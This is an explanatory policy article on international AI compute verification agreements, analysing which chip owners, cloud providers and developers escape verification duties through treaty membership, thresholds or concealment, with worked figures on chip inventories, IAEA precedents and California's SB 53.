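# Actors outside any verification duty in an AI compute agreement, and how they weaken it

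## What a compute agreement checks, and on whom the duties fall

An AI compute agreement is a deal between states that limits the most capable AI by controlling and checking the chips that train and run it. "Compute" means both computing power and the chips that supply it. Member states accept a cap or a reporting rule for work that uses a great many chips. They also accept inspections, because a government is unlikely to restrain its own developers for long if it suspects that a rival is cheating. As of December 2026, no international agreement with compute verification is in force. Researchers have published drafts, and the United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety in much more general terms.

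A compute treaty places verification duties on the states that accept it, and those states then place duties on companies at home, usually only the large ones. An uncovered actor is anyone whose compute or AI work escapes these duties, in law or in practice. How much uncovered actors weaken an agreement depends on what they can do with their compute, but identifying them starts with knowing whom and what the duties cover.

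### Why chips are the point of control

Developers train a modern AI model with software that runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Both consist of arithmetic, which researchers measure in FLOP, or single operations by a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

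An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 1,000 of them run at half that rate, together they perform about 5 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23 days, and a run of 10^22 FLOP takes less than six hours.

Training also needs data and algorithms, but these are far harder to police than chips. Anyone can copy a dataset, and a researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it across a border. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house, power and cool. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,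 a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Their draft agreement is the most useful running example for the questions that follow.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, uses an arms control comparison borrowed from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. A cluster of AI chips falls somewhere between. Its power supply and cooling reveal its location, but the same machines may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Finding the building is therefore easier than establishing what the chips inside have been doing, and the second task exposes things that the owner has good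 reasons to hide.

Compute is also a shifting measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year as algorithms have improved. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took 9 × 10^24, and a limit of 10^24 would have to drop to roughly 10^23 to hold capability constant. Because a fixed limit would permit more capable models over time, their draft treaty restricts some AI research as well as chips.

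### The supply chain

Nine kinds of actor are involved between the design of a chip and the use of a model. Each holds records that could be used in a declaration or help an inspector check one.

| Link | What it does | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs AI chips and usually sells them (Nvidia, AMD) | Orders and first buyers |
| Foundry | Manufactures the chips (TSMC, in Taiwan) | Output of finished wafers |
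| Memory maker | Supplies the fast memory that sits beside each AI chip (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Shipments, as a cross-check on chip numbers |
| Server assembler | Builds chips into servers and racks (Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro) | Serial numbers in each machine |
| Distributor | Resells the servers | Buyers and delivery addresses |
| Owner | Holds the chips, in its own data centre or someone else's | Number, location and power use |
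| Cloud provider | Rents out chips over a network | Customers and hours rented |
| Developer | Trains models | Training runs and their FLOP |
| Deployer | Puts a finished model to work in a product or service | Users and purposes |

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity, trains models and builds them into its products. A start-up may fill only one, training a model on rented chips located in a country where it has no office.

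A handful of foundries and memory makers supply the whole world with advanced AI chips, whereas the chips' owners, renters and deployers are numerous and change all the time. An agreement can therefore count new chips most easily where they are made, but what happens to them later is visible only further down the supply chain. Scher and colleagues would track new chips through the concentrated part of the chain, so that none goes missing before monitoring begins, and then monitor their use in data centres.

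Production records are less useful for chips that left the factory years ago. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips still matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That seems right for a limit on training. A cluster big enough for a forbidden run stays big enough however many chips other people install, and better algorithms make it more useful each year.

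### The parts of a verification duty

A verification duty is a binding obligation to declare chips or activities and to let someone else check the declaration. Its drafters must decide whom it binds, what they must declare and above what threshold, who checks, and what happens after a breach. A gap in any of these terms can leave an actor outside the duty.

Treaties bind states, but most AI chips belong to companies. A state that joins a compute agreement therefore has to pass a law that obliges its companies to comply. A company can escape this duty if its state never joined, or if its state joined but wrote the domestic law too narrowly.

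The bound actor may declare a stock or an activity. A claim to own 20,000 chips in a certain building is about a stock, and an inspector can verify it by counting the chips. A claim to have trained no model above 10^24 FLOP is about an activity, and an inspector cannot verify it by counting chips, because the same chips could have been used for training or inference. One actor does not always know both the stock and the activity. When a cluster is rented, the owner knows where the chips are and the tenant knows what ran on them.

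Thresholds exist because nobody can inspect every computer. A threshold may be an amount of compute, revenue or use. A low threshold covers universities and small firms, which increases the number of inspections, while a high one leaves more room for serious work below it.

The checker could be the rival state's inspectors, a joint body, the actor's own government, or an auditor the actor pays. Rivals trust the first two most, because each side doubts what the other's government says about its own companies. The parties also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond to one. Otherwise, when an undeclared cluster is discovered, they will argue over definitions when they need to be deciding how to respond.

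Voluntary pledges and publication duties resemble verification duties but are weaker. A pledge may ask for the same conduct, but the signer can abandon it without breaking any rule. A duty only to publish is binding, as when a law makes developers post their safety policies online, but it gives nobody the right to inspect what lies behind the published text. Scher and colleagues consider whether states might invite owners to submit their chips for monitoring. They reject the idea because some owners would refuse and, even if all agreed, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The second reason is stronger because, even when everyone is honest, a suspicious rival has no reason to trust a declaration that nobody can test.

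### A ban with inspections: the draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until people learn how to build such systems safely. The draft says this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to recruit every other country, and would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, but each of the two powers could also verify compliance independently.

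The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24. Developers could train freely below 10^22. The ceiling is low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers could not legally repeat either run. They defend the low ceiling on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would only forgo benefits. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will weigh those lost benefits differently, and the draft leaves the thresholds open to negotiation and later revision.

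To enforce these limits, the coalition must know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections (inspections of sites that another party finds suspicious). Owners could keep a cluster of at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inside those facilities, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. They would first need to distinguish inference on existing models, which the draft permits, from the training of new ones. They would also confirm that developers used only approved methods for medium-sized runs, because a novel algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors' visits.

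Research is harder to monitor than hardware, and for this the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and it treats that small number as an advantage. Responses to a breach start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to action to disrupt a project. States that stay out of the agreement would face export controls and then, if they pursued superintelligence, the same escalating responses.

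Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, though nobody has tried the design. They concede that the political will does not exist and that new methods of AI development could undermine the scheme. They also name two actors that could bring it down: countries outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries inside it.

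### A narrower bargain: declaration without a ceiling

The article in War on the Rocks describes a much smaller deal. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and have it monitored. There would be no upper limit on the size of a run. Each country could keep developing AI, and advance warning of the other's large runs would leave it with less fear that the other would suddenly leap ahead.

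National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

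They may not want such a deal, however. If a lead in AI is temporary, both gain from warning. If a large enough lead lasts, the leading state has every reason to conceal what it is doing, and the article grants that it would then have no incentive to take part. The article also stresses a risk that the draft by Scher and colleagues acknowledges more briefly. Records that prove compliance can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis would help inspectors learn these secrets as well as catch cheating.

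The two-country form is a simplification for the sake of argument. A working version would need help from other states that host chips, cloud services or capacity for training spread over several sites. The article's historical example suggests how easily a treaty can leave a gap. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

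### Where things stand in December 2026

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have agreed so far resembles either design. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, a White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". It also recorded an agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The announced terms require no declaration of chips or training runs and give neither side a right to verify what the other tells it. The channel was still not operational by 16 November, and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials,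 according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day, at the White House, Trump told reporters that the two leaders were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no further details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate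 them or how they would apply.

One substantive point came out of Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Because it concerns decisions in war, it would not restrict the training of models even if both armies honoured it perfectly.

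Scher and colleagues expect any full agreement to grow in stages out of confidence-building and transparency measures, which gives optimists some support. An incident line could be a first step. Trump's objection to global rules makes the later stages look distant, although he had also been hostile to AI regulation in general before he announced the guardrails. More may follow soon, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi would meet within days, for the fourth time this year.

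In mid-November the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, which could eventually help keep chips inside a monitoring system. But as VOA describes it, the declaration is a framework for protecting supply chains and does not require the signatories to declare their own chips to one another.

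The closest thing to a scheme of checks within the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It sets out four layers of control for companies that develop or deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

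On paper, the accord includes an outside check, which the US-China statements do not. But the reviewers report to the company's own board, and they review its safeguards, not its chips or the size of its training runs. The wording is also weak. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security Newswire, points out that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. The article's writer had a team that negotiated binding security agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment. The accord does not legally require the signers to change what they do. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing.

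According to the document, its measures could later become law or regulation, but if adopted in their present form, they would still start from a short list of companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, and AMD designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

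## How to work out who is left out

Anyone can easily see who is missing from the White House accord by comparing its six signatures with a list of large technology companies. Finding who is left out of a treaty with thresholds, exemptions and annexes takes more work, and two tests help. A coverage table lists actors against duties to show gaps in the wording. An inventory balance compares the chips that factories have made with the chips that owners have declared, so it can reveal compute that the wording covers but nobody has found.

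### The coverage table

Anyone with the text of a draft can build the table in six steps.

1. Name the activity that the agreement should limit.
2. List every actor who could carry it out or supply the means.
3. For each duty, write down whom it binds, where, above what threshold and with what exemptions.
4. Cross the actors with the duties in a table and mark the blanks.
5. Sort the blanks by cause. An actor may be left out by membership (its state never joined), by definition (the wording or a threshold excludes it) or in practice (the duty applies but nobody sees the actor).
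6. Rank the blanks by the compute that those actors hold.

The first step needs care because a table is valid for only one activity. Scher and colleagues want to stop large training runs, so for their draft the question is who could carry out such a run unseen. Someone more worried about criminals using existing models would put running a finished model at the head of the table. That takes far fewer chips than training one, and the draft permits it, so many more rows would have blanks.

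For the second step, the nine links of the supply chain are a good start, but most need splitting. Two cloud providers in the same business may have different duties because only one is in a member state. Duties may also differ between a company with 10 chips and one with 10,000, or between a commercial data centre and a military one. The list should also include actors who would never appear in an official register, such as a smuggler's customers.

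The third step is to read the articles one by one. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for new models and bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Each state must register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, giving the location, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. The draft also provides for tracking new chips and for export controls on non-party states.

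The agreement has two notable exemptions. Its technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluation, self-driving vehicles and medicine. Sensitive sites, including military ones, may receive less intrusive checks.

Crossing the main actors with these duties gives the following table.

| Actor | Must declare chips? | Does anyone check their use? | Does the training limit apply? | Cause of the gap |
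|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre in a member state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No gap |
| Owner of 17 to 100 H100-equivalents in a member state | Yes | Once found | Yes | In practice, for up to two years |
| Owner of 16 or fewer in a member state | No | No | Yes | By definition |
| Military data centre in a member state | Yes | Perhaps less closely | Yes | Possibly in practice |
| Holder of hidden or smuggled chips in a member state | Yes, above 16 | No | Yes | In practice |
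| Company in a member state that rents chips in a non-party state | No | No | Yes | In practice |
| Customer in a non-party state who rents chips in a member state | The owner does | Yes | Through the owner's state | No gap while checks work |
| Person in a member state who adapts an existing model with under 10^22 FLOP | Only above 16 | Only above 16 | No | By definition |
| Chip factory in a member state | Yes, its output | Not applicable | Not applicable | No gap |
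| Any owner or developer in a non-party state | No | No | No | By membership |

The owner of a 50-chip cluster has a clear legal duty to declare it within 120 days. But the timetable that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft allows two years for finding all clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, because they are small and numerous. In practice, the gap in coverage therefore stays open long after the declaration deadline.

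An agreement can tolerate an actor without duties if somebody else's duty covers the chips that actor uses, which is why the two rows about renting have different outcomes. A customer from a non-party state has no duties, but the chips it rents are in a monitored building, so inspectors can still see a forbidden training run. A company based in a member state breaks the training ban if it rents a large cluster in a non-party state, but no inspector is watching those machines.

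Membership can also mislead, because a non-member can still accept verification. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to join as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. They would encourage a similar arrangement for chips. If Taiwan agreed, the most important factories in the supply chain would have a verification duty even though Taiwan had not signed the treaty.

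The same actor can have duties under one proposal but not another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from several proposals. Among these, *A Narrow Path* would begin to regulate a cluster at 10^17 operations a second, which is about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed, and *Keep the Future Human* would begin at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. A company with 500 H100s would therefore have duties under *A Narrow Path* and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but not under *Keep the Future Human*.

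Drafts differ in whom they bind as well as in their numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has separate tracking schemes for chipmakers, for whoever holds the chips later, and for customers who want large amounts of cloud compute. The third scheme would record who the customers are, what they intend to do and how they use the chips. In a table for that proposal, the row for foreign renters would have its own entry, which would depend less on the chip owner's honesty.

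### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ranking the blanks requires figures, and the public ones come mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI development. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

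Use is a separate question, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own a great deal that their frontier AI laboratories never touch. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. The newest estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025:

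- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of all the compute sold. The individual figures are rough. For example, Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The five developers' share is larger if one counts only the chips that were running. New chips take weeks or months to install, and Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025, depending on the delay. The developers used 38% of the higher figure and about half of the lower one. In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI concluded that they probably used less than half of the world total, and the newer estimates still support this unless installation was slow.

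An agreement's reach therefore depends heavily on whether it binds developers or owners.

| Who must declare | Compute reached (H100-equivalents) | Share of all sales | Compute left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five best-resourced developers | 6.1 million | 31% | 13.9 million |
| The five largest owners | 14.2 million | 71% | 5.8 million |
| Every owner | 20 million, if all comply | 100% | Whatever owners hide |

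A duty on the five developers would leave more than two-thirds of the compute uncovered. That compute belongs to smaller AI developers, cloud companies that can rent it to others, and firms that use it for recommendations, image generation or biology, so it can't be assumed to be idle or harmless. A duty on developers also has to track who is using which chips, because tenants change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its rival xAI (now part of SpaceX) still owns.

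Binding just the five largest companies that own chips more than doubles the agreement's reach. It would cover most of the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, although the owners could report the chips more easily than the work done on them. Extending the duty to every owner brings in the remaining 29%, but it means dealing with a large and changing group of smaller firms, universities and governments.

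These shares are by company, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break them down by location. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues would require each state to declare the clusters in its jurisdiction. If that means its territory, an American company's data centre in a non-party state could be left off the register even though the company's headquarters are in a member state. Drafters could avoid this by binding companies wherever their chips are, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter.

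The balance between owners and developers may also shift. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80% within five years. A duty on a few developers would then cover most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI doubts that growth could continue at that pace without dramatic changes to the economy.

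### The inventory balance

A coverage table shows who should declare chips, not whether they have done so. To test that, an inspector needs a count that does not come from the owners:

unaccounted compute = chips made − chips declared − chips retired

Nuclear inspectors have long made a similar calculation. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes how a facility gives the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, location and form of each item. The agency then compares the lists with what its inspectors find and looks for signs of loss or diversion. Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. The equivalent of the itemised list would be a confidential hardware inventory for each data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the authority to demand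 one.

No agreement is in force, so the "declared" term is zero today, but estimates of ownership can stand in for it. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. (They call the units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.) Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

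Suppose that an agreement came into force with these numbers, and that only the named companies and the Chinese ones declared their chips. They have bought 16.8 million H100-equivalents. If they have scrapped 0.5 million of these, they declare 16.3 million, and the balance is

20.2 − 16.3 − 0.5 = 3.4 million

Every term has an error, however. Assume, purely for illustration, that the production figure could be wrong by 2 million in either direction, the declarations by 0.2 million and the retirements by 0.3 million. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

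√(2.0² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 2.0 million

The unaccounted compute then lies between about 1.4 and 5.4 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to support an accusation against anyone. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the production figure, so recounting the data centres more carefully would hardly help. If inspectors could count production to within 0.2 million, the combined error would fall to about 0.4 million, and the range would narrow to between 3.0 and 3.8 million.

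An outside estimate could plausibly be off by 2 million. Nvidia does not consistently publish its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI infers them from the company's revenue and chip prices. For Google's own chips, Epoch AI's central estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The ownership data cover five chip designers and omit smaller ones, as well as chips that the makers have not yet sold.

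Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so on any given day some of the "missing" chips are in a warehouse or on a lorry.

Inspectors with access to chip factories could do much better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, proposes inventory audits at the factories and a documented chain of custody for each transfer. Registering chips when they are made would be even more effective.

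Owners also need to provide evidence that they have retired chips, or they could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

Sources also differ in how they convert chips to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent mainly by 16-bit speed. The two scales agree for the H100 but may diverge for other chips, so a difference in conversion could look like missing compute. A real balance should count physical chips by model and serial number, and convert them only at the end.

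These figures make it possible to attempt the sixth step for the draft by Scher and colleagues. If only the United States and China have joined, owners left out by membership hold at most about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, because the companies that Epoch AI names are American. That limit does not count any chips that American companies keep in non-party states. The true number is probably much lower, since many of the smaller owners must also be American. Hidden chips come next, at perhaps a million, though the two groups overlap. Owners of 16 chips or fewer probably come last. Scher and colleagues do not expect many such loose chips, but nobody seems to have counted them.

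### What one per cent could do

An accountant might be content with 99% coverage. For a limit on training, the last 1% can be enough to defeat the purpose. One per cent of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose that each performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and that the chips achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

200,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

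This is about 600 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. A cluster of that size would pass 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours.

The figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that all the chips work together on a single run. To do that, they would need fast connections and either a common owner or owners who cooperate. Most of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to many small, unconnected organisations.

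However, spreading the chips across many sites gives only limited protection. If the 200,000 chips were split among 200 sites of 1,000 each, every site could reach about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, three times the ceiling. With 2,000 sites of 100 chips, each would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the ceiling but well within the range that requires approval. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this protection further.

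How much the missing chips matter also depends on the training limit. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. Even if the 200,000 chips all worked together, they would need almost five months to reach that limit, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to notice. A lower limit makes each missing chip more dangerous to the agreement, so the drafts with the lowest limits need the most complete inventories.

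One per cent of the world's stock of AI compute is a growing amount. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that happened, 1% would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state can pass every check on what it declares and still hide other work, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly compared its declared nuclear material with its records. The material was where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting all along.

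Iraq's declaration was largely correct, meaning that most of what it listed was as described, but it was badly incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there. To test completeness, they have to look at unlisted sites, which they had little practical opportunity to do before 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can accept on top of their ordinary safeguards. It allows inspectors to look for undeclared material and, as Scher and colleagues note, to interview operators during their visits.

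Undeclared chips can be easier to detect than undeclared uranium. The IAEA's calculations for Iraq began with what Iraq itself had declared, so material that Iraq never mentioned could not show up as a shortfall. For chips, the starting count can come from a few factories, most of them outside the countries where the chips end up. Chips that nobody declared would then show up as a shortfall, even if every declaration were correct. This advantage shrinks when a state makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. A government that controlled both the factory and the data centre could leave the same chips out of both counts, and no shortfall would appear.

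A shortfall also does not show where the missing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 78% of the world's AI compute but had identified which buildings housed it for only 15%. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and using public sources, so governments could surely do better.

Small sites are hard for anyone to find. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test on satellite images in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the four smaller ones. They think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the owner is actively hiding the site.

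Inspectors would therefore need other sources. Krawec suggests a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records, and rates it highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's trackers already do part of this job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes also using records from companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Checking for hidden rooms would address a problem close to the one at Tuwaitha. Baker and colleagues admit that sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with their methods if the operators keep secrets well.

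Inspectors eventually have to enter a suspicious building. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. But the order requires consensus on the Council, so either the United States or China could veto a search of its own territory. The other would then have to rely only on its own intelligence agencies and reports from whistleblowers.

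## Compute owners, cloud providers and developers that thresholds leave out

If the law that implements a treaty covers only "developers", or only clusters above a certain size, companies outside those limits can operate openly and have nothing to declare. These gaps arise even in states that have joined the treaty and fully intend to comply.

No country has yet written a law to carry out a compute treaty. Drafters would probably start from their existing AI rules, and most American rules for frontier AI follow California's.

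### A law that binds developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

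Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Only large developers can be fined, at up to $1 million per violation (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train an enormous model and face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring its duties.

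All these duties fall on developers, so most owners of chips have none.

| Actor | Duties under SB 53 | When duties would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre owner | None | If it trained a frontier model itself |
| Specialised GPU cloud, which rents out AI chips | None | If it trained a frontier model itself |
| Colocation landlord, which rents space and power to the owners of machines | None | If it trained a frontier model itself |
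| University | None for models up to 10^26 operations | Above that, as for any other developer |
| Trading firm with a private cluster | None for models that only predict prices | If it trained a general-purpose model above 10^26 |

Whether the law covers a university depends on the state. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests as SB 53 but, as Gluck notes, exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. KPMG (2026) lists another New York exclusion for Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions. California has no such exemption, though few universities could afford a run of 10^26 operations.

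If the trading firm's model only forecasts prices, SB 53 doesn't cover it at any size, because it isn't a general-purpose model. If the firm trained a general-purpose model above the compute threshold but kept it in-house, it would become a frontier developer. It still wouldn't have to publish a release report, because the law requires one only when a developer makes the model available to a third party. It would need a safety framework if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

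A private cluster can also do a great deal of work before it comes near the line. Suppose that the firm owns 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their peak speed:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations a second

A firm that needs about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 operations could finish a run of 10^24, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in less than three. It could train a hundred models at that ceiling in the time it would need for one frontier model as California's SB 53 defines it. SB 53 counts compute separately for each model, so the hundred runs together would not trigger a duty under it.

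Amendments intended to answer opponents' concerns narrowed the bill, according to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters as well, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

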